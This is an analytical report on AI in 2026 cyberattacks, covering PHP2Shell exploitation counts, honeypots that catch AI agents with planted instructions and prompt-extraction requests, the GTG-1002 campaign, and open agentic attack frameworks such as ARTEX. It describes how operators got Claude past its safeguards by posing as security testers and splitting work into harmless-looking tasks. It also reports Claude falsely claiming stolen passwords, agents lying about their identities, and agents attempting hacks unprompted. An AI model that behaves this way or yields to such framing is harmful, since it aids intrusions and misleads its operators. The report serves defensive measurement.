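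AI can find flaws as well as exploit them. Garrity checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Anthropic announced more than 23,000 findings by its Claude model. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others, because 1.3% is close to the general rate of 1.4%. But the general rate includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication, while most AI-found flaws are recent. About 0.6% of new CVEs were known to have been exploited within a month, so AI-found flaws could turn out to be exploited more often than average once they have been public for as long.

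AI's most likely effect so far is indirect. If AI-assisted discovery caused much of the 45% jump in CVEs, it also helped lower the median time to exploit, simply by adding recent flaws. Measuring a direct effect would require knowing how attackers wrote their exploits, which the lists don't record. VulnCheck's figures also end in June 2026, so they don't cover any model released since.

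## PHP2Shell, October 2026: many attempts, few confirmed break-ins

Roughly 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, including every WordPress site. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Within a day, attackers had made millions of attempts to exploit them. By the end of October, public reports described fewer than a hundred successes, more than half of them on decoy servers.

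### Two old flaws and an early leak

Both flaws lie in how PHP cleans up after a web request that fails, for example by running out of memory. An attacker can trigger the failure so that PHP uses memory it has already released or not yet filled in. An attacker who has enough control over that memory's contents can make the server run commands. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a security company's report on its decoys, lists every version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11 as affected.

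The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that AI-assisted researchers turned a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits in two weeks. The two years probably count from when the bug was first reported, since the affected versions go back much further.

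PHP's developers planned to keep details of the flaws secret until they released the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. But details and sample exploit code leaked on 20 October, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), so for some hours attackers had a description of the flaws while site owners had no patch. Many owners took their sites offline. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that they included Japanese banks and airlines. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) adds government agencies and media organisations, and notes that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had broken in.

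Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that in planning for the patch, the agency had assumed attackers would move much faster than they did. Many in the security industry were braced for mass exploitation, meaning successful attacks on large numbers of servers regardless of who owned them.

### The dispute over the earliest attempt

Companies disagree by four days about when the attacks began. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a running log of the main reports, quotes Amazon's account of an attempt on one of its decoys on 17 October. The sender used a commercial anonymising service, which Amazon took as a sign of an attacker, but Amazon couldn't tell how the sender had learned of the flaws. The sender could also have been someone who had been told about them in confidence and wanted to test an exploit. PHP's developers had reserved the CVE numbers on 12 October,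 so several people must already have known.

Everyone else's records start later. OffSeq's decoys received suspiciously large requests at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, but these lacked the field that marks a clear PHP2Shell attempt, so OffSeq has less confidence in them. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) puts the first related traffic at 08:36 on 21 October, from a scanner that identified itself as "php2shell-scan". CrowdSec blocked its first request at 10:37, only 24 minutes after releasing its detection rule, so that time is weak evidence of when attackers started.

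All these records show attempts before the patch, but only Amazon's shows one before the leak. The time to exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore minus four days if a single request to a single decoy counts, and about zero otherwise. Amazon couldn't say whether any of the early attempts it recorded would have worked on a real system.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's date doesn't contradict this, because somebody had evidently told PHP's developers about the flaws by 12 October.

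### Why the counts differ

At least five organisations published counts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives the counts from Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave Cloudflare's in a post. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| | Where it recorded attacks | Period | Sources | Attempts | Attempts per source |
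|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | a small set of decoys | 20–22 October | 9 | no total | – |
| CrowdSec | servers of 771 organisations | 21–25 October | 1,187 | 10,073 | 8 |
| Delft | decoys and a network telescope | to 26 October | over 600 | over 50,000 | about 80 |
| GreyNoise | decoys | 21–28 October | 414 | 209,276 | 505 |
| Cloudflare | its customers' websites | to early 22 October | no total | millions | – |

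CrowdSec counted nearly three times as many sources as GreyNoise but only a twentieth as many attempts. Much of the difference is probably because CrowdSec's sensors protect real servers and block requests, which gives visitors little reason to continue. Half of CrowdSec's sources sent one request in five days, and 82% sent three or fewer. GreyNoise's decoys let visitors continue. Known PHP2Shell techniques need several requests to the same server, so a persistent visitor can add hundreds of attempts to a decoy's total. GreyNoise also leaves out sources that it considers benign.

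Cloudflare's figure is large mainly because it handles traffic for so many websites. Prince described thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. He didn't separate attackers from researchers. Fastly, another company that carries web traffic, warned that two other campaigns running at the same time looked like PHP2Shell, so a loose filter would have counted them too.

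CrowdSec's and Delft's counts differ on whether attacks were increasing. CrowdSec recorded 612 new sources on Thursday 22 October and then about 130 a day through the weekend. It considers 405 of Thursday's sources a single fleet. Those addresses appeared within five hours and never came back, and 72% of them had attacked React2Shell in the previous 90 days. Delft recorded its busiest hour so far on the morning of 26 October, with more than 5,100 requests. Both can be right, because existing sources could have sent more requests while the number of new sources held steady.

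The number of attacking sources in the first week was also a poor warning sign. GreyNoise counted 362 for React2Shell five days after its disclosure and 414 for PHP2Shell after seven, yet attackers had broken into dozens of organisations through React2Shell within its first week. The growth rate was more informative. CrowdSec's count of React2Shell sources grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

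### One success per 105,000 attempts

GreyNoise's count is the most useful for comparing attempts with compromises, because some of its decoys ran vulnerable versions of PHP and could record a successful attack. By 28 October it had confirmed two:

$$\frac{209{,}276\ \text{attempts}}{414\ \text{sources}} \approx 505\ \text{per source}, \qquad \frac{209{,}276\ \text{attempts}}{2\ \text{successes}} \approx 105{,}000\ \text{per success}.$$

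Both successes came from the same address in Germany, 88 minutes apart. The attacker got the decoy to contact the attacker's machine and then wait five seconds, which is enough to prove that an exploit works.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if they had been independent, they would be consistent with anything from one success per 29,000 attempts to one per 860,000. A day later the total had reached at least six (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Unless attempts also rose sharply that day, the rate roughly tripled.

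Even with more data, this ratio wouldn't be a success rate for real servers, because two biases distort it in opposite directions. It is too low for a vulnerable machine facing a competent attacker, since many of the 209,276 attempts couldn't have worked on any machine. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck calls many of the circulating exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". Sansec, another security company, tested the public exploits and found that none worked against a default installation. GreyNoise also doesn't separate attempts on its vulnerable decoys from attempts on its other decoys.

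A vulnerable decoy is easier to break into than a busy website. Operating systems place a program's memory at random locations (address space layout randomisation, or ASLR), so the attacker first has to work out where things are. The attack then needs successive requests to reach the same part of the server, known as a worker process. They usually do on a decoy with no other visitors, but on a real site other people's requests get in the way. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, far more than GreyNoise recorded, but he said he had chosen a setup with a single worker process to make the attack easier.

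The ratio also leaves out attackers who never touched a decoy, and they did most of the known damage.

### Who took part

Many of the early visitors were only looking for vulnerable servers. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel said that somebody had built a scanner that could identify them remotely, and that several groups probably had target lists ready in case a good exploit appeared. Other visitors were trying code they had found online. VulnCheck counted hundreds of supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub, but very few were legitimate.

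Botnet operators joined the attacks within two days. The security company Cobalt linked some attempts to a Mirai botnet, and Arctic Wolf linked others to the Potassium botnet. Adding a new exploit had roughly doubled Mirai's size in 2016, but this time the exploit didn't work. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed a successful compromise by 23 October.

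Suspected state groups scanned much less. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company CYFIRMA attributes, with moderate confidence, to an operator affiliated with North Korea's Lazarus Group. The operator used 21 compromised machines to slowly probe only 216 servers, and abandoned any machine that a target blocked. CYFIRMA didn't report any break-ins from these probes. A campaign this small would hardly change the totals in the table.

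### Confirmed and retracted break-ins

*Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), by the security company Dream, describes the largest known set of compromises. Dream found the files of a suspected Chinese attacker who had targeted one vendor's firewalls, which run PHP on their management pages. The attacker used FOFA, a Chinese search engine similar to Shodan, to list about 19,000 of these firewalls, cut the list to about 5,000, and then kept only the 240 that were in four countries and ran a suitable software version. The attacker took full control of 25 of them, or 24 by the count Dream gave to Greig.

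That is about one target in ten, compared with one attempt in 105,000 on GreyNoise's decoys. The two rates aren't directly comparable because an attack on one target takes several attempts, but no plausible number of attempts per target would explain the difference. The attacker had a private exploit tailored to these firewalls, with settings for individual versions, and combined it with a separate Linux flaw to gain full control.

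On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker only left a way to get back in. The attacker went further in a network affiliated with the US government, stealing login credentials. Most of the attacks came on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the patch. Dream traces the operation's setup to 8 October, but an attacker can prepare servers and tools without knowing which flaw they will be used to exploit.

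Dream's evidence is the attacker's own logs and scripts, and the company hasn't named the vendor or the victims. CISA declined to comment on the report. Hutchins thought the campaign looked like the work of a known Chinese group that targets firewalls and routers. The account is detailed and fairly convincing, but it comes mostly from one company.

Two earlier reports of successful attacks were withdrawn or qualified within the week. Sophos withdrew its report on 22 October, saying it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. On 23 October Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency and reached password hashes within two hours. Two days later it said it couldn't confirm that the attackers had got in through the PHP2Shell flaws. Someone had attacked a vulnerable PHP application at the agency, but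 the break-in may have been unrelated to that application.

### AI-written exploits and AI attackers

Calif's work shows that AI helped people build exploits for PHP2Shell, and the industry then tried to repeat that work on a large scale. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr told SC Media UK that everybody had been "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" for nearly a week, meaning that they were paying for language models to work on it. Despite that effort, he saw no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation.

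Skilled teams had privately produced several reliable exploits. VulnCheck developed a way around ASLR, and Trail of Bits, another security company, had an exploit that its chief executive said worked against ordinary servers under load. But even with AI assistance, no reliable exploit had become public within a week.

There is much less evidence that AI agents carried out any of the attacks. Unit 42 suspected an agent in the European case partly because the attacker's commands printed a heading above each block of output, which makes the output easier for a model to read. But people also write scripts that print headings, so this is weak evidence. The retraction doesn't affect the observation, but it removes the link to PHP2Shell.

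On the attacker's system, Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and aiscan, an AI-powered attack tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream thought AI had probably helped with the roughly 40 scripts the attacker used after breaking in, because their style and comments were consistent, but it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. It concluded that the operation didn't appear to be fully autonomous. The totals in the table don't distinguish agents from ordinary scripts, so they aren't a count of agent attacks.

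### Overreaction or near miss?

Public attention moved on before the expected wave of break-ins arrived. On 29 October the security company Wiz still knew of no public exploit that worked against an arbitrary server. Tsai's log, last updated on 13 November, records no mass exploitation. By 3 December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws found by AI that month.

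The rival view is that fast patching prevented a disaster. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes researchers racing to fix the flaws as details leaked. Some of the patching was certainly fast. *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) reports that WordPress.com had protected the sites it hosts by the evening of 21 October. The hosting company DreamHost had updated its whole network by about the next day. As with Heartbleed, a few large companies could protect many sites at once.

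But patching can't explain most of the calm in the first days. On 22 October Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million, or 2.4%, on fixed ones. The true share of fixed services was higher, because some suppliers add the fix without changing the version number. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) explains that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports PHP 8.3.6. But even if owners had fixed half of the services, some 20 million would have remained unpatched. React2Shell's attackers had found plenty of victims when a scan showed about 77,000 unpatched addresses.

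There were probably few confirmed break-ins in October because the attack was hard to carry out and the people who could do it didn't publish their exploits. Patching matters more for what happened afterwards, because later exploits won't work on servers fixed in October. Nobody appears to have published good enough data on patching over time to show how much risk it removed.

Taking a bank's website down for a few hours was reasonable despite the lack of break-ins since then, whether or not the forecasts were right. On 21 October, an owner knew that exploit code had leaked but couldn't know that most of it was useless.

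The forecasts had mixed results. The BSI's planning assumption that attackers would move quickly was wrong. By 23 October dozens of experts were telling Greig that mass exploitation was unlikely for the moment, and they were right. Hutchins, more careful than most, expected ASLR to hinder mass exploitation but thought nobody could predict for how long.

Several of the most alarming forecasts were conditional. Andrew Obadiaru of Cobalt said that once botnets had a working technique, defenders would have "days, not weeks" to catch up. CrowdSec expected attacks to rise within days of a public exploit that worked on default PHP. Neither forecast can be scored until such an exploit appears. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo predicted that new attacks would use the same flaws for many months, against other kinds of equipment as well as websites. The firewall campaign fits that prediction,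 but six weeks is too short to judge it.

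## The first counts of AI agents among attackers

Few honeypots can distinguish AI agents from ordinary scripts. The main exception is a small one that Palisade Research has run since late 2024. By early 2026, it had recorded more than 21 million attack attempts and 14 possible agents.

### How the honeypot recognises an agent

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a common SSH honeypot, or decoy server, modified to send visitors text containing instructions for an AI. The instructions appear in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. A script ignores them because it can't understand text. An agent passes the text it receives to a language model, which may follow the instructions. If the visitor follows them, the honeypot then sends a prompt for it to reveal the instructions its operator gave it.

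A curious person might also obey a hidden instruction, so Palisade measures how fast the visitor replies. In trials, agents built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o replied in 1.2 seconds on average and usually in less than 1.7, while people need several seconds to read and type. Speed alone wouldn't identify an agent, since ordinary bots reply in about 0.7 seconds. Palisade calls a visitor that obeys a hidden instruction a potential agent, or a confirmed agent if it also replies fast enough.

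One visitor obeyed an instruction but failed the speed test. It often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

Palisade Research ran the decoy on ten addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that looked sensitive, and had Shodan and Censys list it. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. By December 2025 the project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. The latest count, in a May report on detecting AI attackers by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is over 21 million attempts as of early 2026, with the same 14 potential and three confirmed agents.

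### How rare the agents were

The rates follow directly:

$$\frac{21\ \text{million attempts}}{14\ \text{potential agents}} = 1.5\ \text{million}, \qquad \frac{21\ \text{million attempts}}{3\ \text{confirmed agents}} = 7\ \text{million}.$$

So few agents were detected that chance alone makes these rates very uncertain. The last column below gives the 95% confidence intervals, assuming the detections were independent.

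| What is counted | Number | Attempts for each one | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential agents | 14 | 1.5 million | 0.9–2.7 million |
| Addresses they came from | 7 | 3 million | 1.5–7.5 million |
| Confirmed agents | 3 | 7 million | 2.4–34 million |

The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, and two of those produced four each. Because the agents weren't independent, the second row is a better guide than the first.

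The choice of unit affects the estimate more than chance does. Most SSH attempts are password guesses by scripts, and the busiest source on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts. An agent that logs in and looks around counts as one detection, compared with all those guesses. Palisade doesn't publish the number of sources, but if the average source made 100 attempts, there were about 210,000 sources, and the seven agent addresses were one in 30,000. That share is still small, but it is 100 times higher than the share counted by attempts.

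The detection method has also become less reliable. In 2024 the best hidden instruction worked every time on the test agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) finds such instructions generally unreliable against the most capable models, and says that they also warn an agent that it is in a trap. Reworr worked on both papers, so he is partly assessing his own method.

That might explain why Palisade found eight potential agents in the first 8.1 million attempts, six in the next 8.5 million and none in the 4 million or more after that, even as attackers elsewhere used AI more and more. Newer agents may have ignored the instructions, or attackers may have used them on targets other than SSH servers. The drop could also be chance, since at the earlier rate only about two new addresses would have turned up in the last stretch.

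Even if the detector caught only one agent in 100, the true number would be 1,400, or one for every 15,000 attempts, so agents were still very rare in this traffic up to early 2026. But the traffic is mostly indiscriminate password guessing, which scripts already do well and cheaply, so agents are less likely to appear there than almost anywhere else.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic could observe one campaign much more closely because the attackers were using its own model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

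The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms doing legitimate tests. Their software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the target's systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data. People approved the move from looking to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take.

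Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it doesn't define that percentage, and its own examples don't quite match it. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Taking the middle of each range, people contributed about 5% of the working time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that the estimate may instead be too high, since it may leave out the work of building the attack software. They also note that Anthropic published no evidence for its attribution to China. The report is good evidence that an agent can do most of an intrusion, but the 80–90% estimate isn't suitable for comparisons with other campaigns.

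If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets. The attacker who used PHP2Shell on firewalls got into about one in ten, also after choosing targets carefully. Two campaigns are too few to establish a base rate, but these success rates are roughly 60 to 120 times the Sality botnet's rate of one in 600 from mass scanning on a university network in 2011.

Claude also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Investigators who recover an agent's logs will have to check the claims in them too, or they will count too many compromises.

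### The Bissa scanner

In April 2026, investigators found an attacker's server open to the internet, which revealed a more ordinary use of AI. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for React2Shell and logged more than 900 compromises. The operator ran a fixed exploit against ready-made lists of targets and collected the settings files where web applications keep passwords and keys. The scanner sent a one-line summary of each success to the operator's phone through Telegram.

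The scanning and exploitation were conventional, but the operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, work out why it was missing targets and plan improvements. The operator also ran OpenClaw, another program for AI agents, on the same server. The DFIR Report concludes that AI made it more efficient to collect the stolen data and pick out the most valuable victims. It gives no figure for the improvement, and there is no earlier version of the operation without AI to compare it with.

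If "millions" means at least two million, the operation broke into fewer than one target in 2,000, a lower success rate than Sality's. AI didn't need to raise that rate to make the operation worthwhile, because after 900 break-ins the scarce resource is someone's time to review the results.

The case also shows how incomplete public victim counts are. In December 2025, the published totals for React2Shell were 30 to 50 organisations. A few months later, one careless operator's server held evidence of 900 compromises.

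### What AI companies and the press can count

GTG-1002 and Bissa are single cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, the kind of work GTG-1002 automated.

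The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise. They chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough information about them, so the study describes what a selected group of attackers did with Claude and doesn't give a total for AI attacks.

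By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal case, an operator copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical.

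AI Hacking Incidents (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, gives a wider but shallower count. It lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, or 2.5 times as many per month. The share of reported cases in which AI did some of the attack work itself also rose, from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases since 2023.

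The growth is probably real, though companies have also been looking harder for AI and have good commercial reasons to announce finding it. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Each entry is one operation, so a campaign with 30 targets counts the same as one with 900 victims.

### Agents that look like scripts, and scripts that pose as AI

A server's owner sees only network traffic, and an agent's traffic often comes from an ordinary tool. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available scanners and password crackers. When an agent starts such a tool, the tool exchanges data with the target, and the model may receive only a summary of the results. In that case, a hidden instruction never reaches the model. In the Bissa case, even a perfect detector on the victim's side would have recorded a script, because a script carried out the attack.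 Counts made at the target are therefore too low, by an unknown amount.

Scripts that claim to be AI, by contrast, inflate the count. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials*, from August 2026, describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. The scanners were looking for exposed passwords and keys. Each program that visits a website supplies its own name, and nothing in the request proves that the name is true.

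Six of the names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal volume. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* reports that none of the addresses belonged to the companies named, and that the software behind them had used more than 1,500 other names in the previous 90 days. The software never requested robots.txt, the file that sets out a website's rules for crawlers, whereas Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more than any other. Anyone who counted AI traffic by name would have recorded several AI companies hunting for passwords, when it was probably one scanner. The requests wouldn't show whether an AI agent was running it.

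The names that real agents give are no more reliable. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of an older model. On one decoy service, 13 of the 15 models tested gave the name of the same 2024 version of Claude at least once.

AI agents sometimes attack without a human telling them to. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried to hack three public data providers in May and June 2026. The records studied show no sign that any attempt succeeded.

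### What better measurement would need

Researchers first need to know how often a detector fails. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call for systematic tests of agent honeypots against many kinds of agent, including ones that try to hide, for example by slowing down to a human pace. Any figure for the number of agents missed is a guess until the detection rate is measured. Researchers could then use that rate to turn Palisade's count of 14 into an estimate with a margin of error.

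*Say Shibboleth* partly does this. Its decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as access keys, but first require a short written explanation, as many real companies do, so they don't rely on an agent obeying a stray instruction. Models differ in how they write, so the text helps to identify them. Pasquini and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time by combining the writing with the name the agent gave. The writing remained useful even when they told the agents to lie about their names. A fixed script would presumably struggle to write a suitable explanation. But these were simulated attacks by known models, and nobody has yet used this method to publish a count of real attackers.

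Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attack agent identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. People have been easier to fool. In a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers attacked decoys on a network, even those warned about them.

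They also want a wider range of decoys, including imitations of industrial systems and decoys inside company networks, which intruders reach only after breaking in. Organisations would have to pool their results, since attackers can split one operation between several AI companies' models, and openly available models may have no company watching them. Everyone would also need the same definitions of an AI agent and of the degree of automation. Otherwise, future figures like the 80–90% one will be just as hard to interpret.

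A small honeypot network can also take years to detect growth in the number of agents. Detecting a doubling between two equally long periods with 80% reliability takes about two dozen detections in the first period. Palisade averaged one potential agent a month up to December 2025, so it would need about two years of data before a doubling and another two years after it. A network about 24 times as large could detect a doubling from one month to the next. Money isn't the obstacle to building a larger network. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that Palisade's honeypot costs about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run, while Amazon's network of tens of thousands of decoys costs at least $11 million a year. They recommend that organisations with existing honeypots add tests for agents, even basic ones, which would be the quickest way to get a larger sample.

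Another option is to look for the attackers' own servers. In November, Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 AI attack frameworks.

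## ARTEX and other open AI attack frameworks in 2026

ARTEX, the framework that Shadowserver's scans find most often, is a free security-testing program that a Chinese developer published in the summer of 2026. Attackers began using it within weeks. By early December the FBI and CISA had issued three warnings about ARTEX and similar tools, and scanners had found thousands of copies running on the open internet. These are the largest counts so far of anything connected with AI attackers, but many of the people running them may not be attacking anyone.

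Similar open frameworks already existed in 2025. The consulting firm Ankura (2025) reported that criminals were using HexStrike-AI, which combines more than 150 security tools, to exploit newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment.

### From release to the FBI's warnings

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates ARTEX's release to July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, gives August. The FBI also reports that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked ARTEX within ten weeks of its release. If those ten weeks ended when the developer took the code down on 8 October, ARTEX came out around 30 July, so the two dates may be only days apart. Malicious use had begun by August.

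The developer, Autumn-27 on GitHub, said ARTEX was for authorised tests and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The removal came a day after CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked the tool to data thefts from South Korean financial institutions. By then so many other people had the code that the removal made little difference. The FBI lists modified copies, archived copies and a paid version called ARTEX PRO. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) reported hundreds of forks in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, published by the security company Wiz. Attackers soon used the forks too, and TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*, from 12 November, describes thefts of cloud credentials with one called AntiFox.

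The FBI's alert of 13 November covered only ARTEX. On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) extended the warning to such frameworks in general, also naming Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) did the same on 5 December and added law enforcement to the targeted sectors. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The December notice dates the campaigns to "at least October", but the 13 November alert had already dated ARTEX attacks to August, so October is too late a start date for forecasts.

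The November alert became famous partly because it came out during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority. A post about it drew more than five million views. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX, and an FBI official quoted in ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) saw no connection either.

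### How it works and which models it runs on

The operator of ARTEX types a goal in ordinary language, and the program divides the work, from finding a way in to copying data, among several specialised agents. People still choose the targets. GTG-1002 had to build its own software of this kind in 2025, but by 2026 anyone could download similar tools.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from an outside company. It works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' consoles that researchers have examined, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

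Attackers also mix models. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Claude Code in a single campaign. Anthropic's records of banned accounts can cover only the Claude part of such a campaign, and they miss any campaign run entirely on DeepSeek. The evidence on model choice is also biased, because researchers mostly get to examine the consoles of careless operators.

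### Counting consoles

*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that in early November Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console, the web page from which an operator runs the program. Some of these machines were part of the same deployment, and Censys estimated that there were about 815 distinct deployments. The FBI gives a figure of over 1,600 for early November. Greig traces that figure to the same research, so Censys may have updated its count.

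Shadowserver looks for 15 frameworks, and on 23 November it found about 4,200 exposed instances of them. Nearly half were in Asia and over a third in North America. ARTEX made up around 70% of instances on most days. On 22 November, for example, it accounted for about 2,600 of the nearly 3,700 found.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) repeats a count by The Hacker News of 8,427 ARTEX consoles in crawl data from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the code. The 8,427 figure is the largest but also the least certain, because ThreatRoundup doesn't explain who collected the data or what counted as one console.

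| What the number covers | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with an exposed ARTEX console | 4 November | 1,465 |
| Distinct deployments among those machines | 4 November | about 815 |
| Exposed ARTEX instances, calculated from the 70% share | 22 November | about 2,600 |
| Exposed instances of all 15 frameworks | 23 November | about 4,200 |
| ARTEX consoles seen at any time | 1 June–24 November | 8,427 |

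Most of the gap between 8,427 and the other figures comes from counting over nearly six months instead of on one day. After the removal, about 160 new consoles a day appeared in the crawl data. If around 1,600 were visible at any one time, each stayed visible for about ten days on average. An operator who moved to a new rented server every ten days would add five consoles to the total between the removal and 24 November.

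ARTEX's growth in November is harder to measure. A rise from 1,465 to 2,600 instances in 18 days would be an increase of nearly 80%. At that pace, ARTEX alone would have added almost 400 instances between 17 and 22 November, but Shadowserver's total for all frameworks fell slightly over those days. Either growth had stopped by then or the two scanners detect different things, and the second probably explains much of the difference between their counts.

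Shadowserver's daily figures also jump for reasons that can have little to do with attackers. The total rose by about 500 between 22 and 23 November, mostly because instances of a framework called PentestCode tripled to over 600. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have independently started using it on the same day. One operator could have installed many copies, or Shadowserver could have got better at recognising them.

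The removal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, since 90% of the consoles in the crawl data appeared afterwards. But the news that led the developer to withdraw the code also made other people aware of it, including researchers who wanted to study it. These counts don't show whether ARTEX would have spread faster without the removal.

### Why a console is not an attacker

Some exposed consoles belong to professional testers and researchers, and one operator can run several, which inflates the count as a measure of attackers. Nobody has published a good estimate of the testers' and researchers' share. The count also misses consoles behind a firewall or on a private network, which scanners can't detect, so the FBI thinks the true number of deployments is probably much higher.

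The public count of ARTEX installations is large only because ARTEX came with its console open to the internet, often with a standard password, and many operators never changed these careless defaults. If a popular fork closed the console by default, the count could fall sharply while the attacks continued.

Even a perfect count of attackers wouldn't give the volume of attacks. One ARTEX controller that CrowdStrike watched in October was used to target organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, but it counts as one console, the same as a copy that a student installed and never used.

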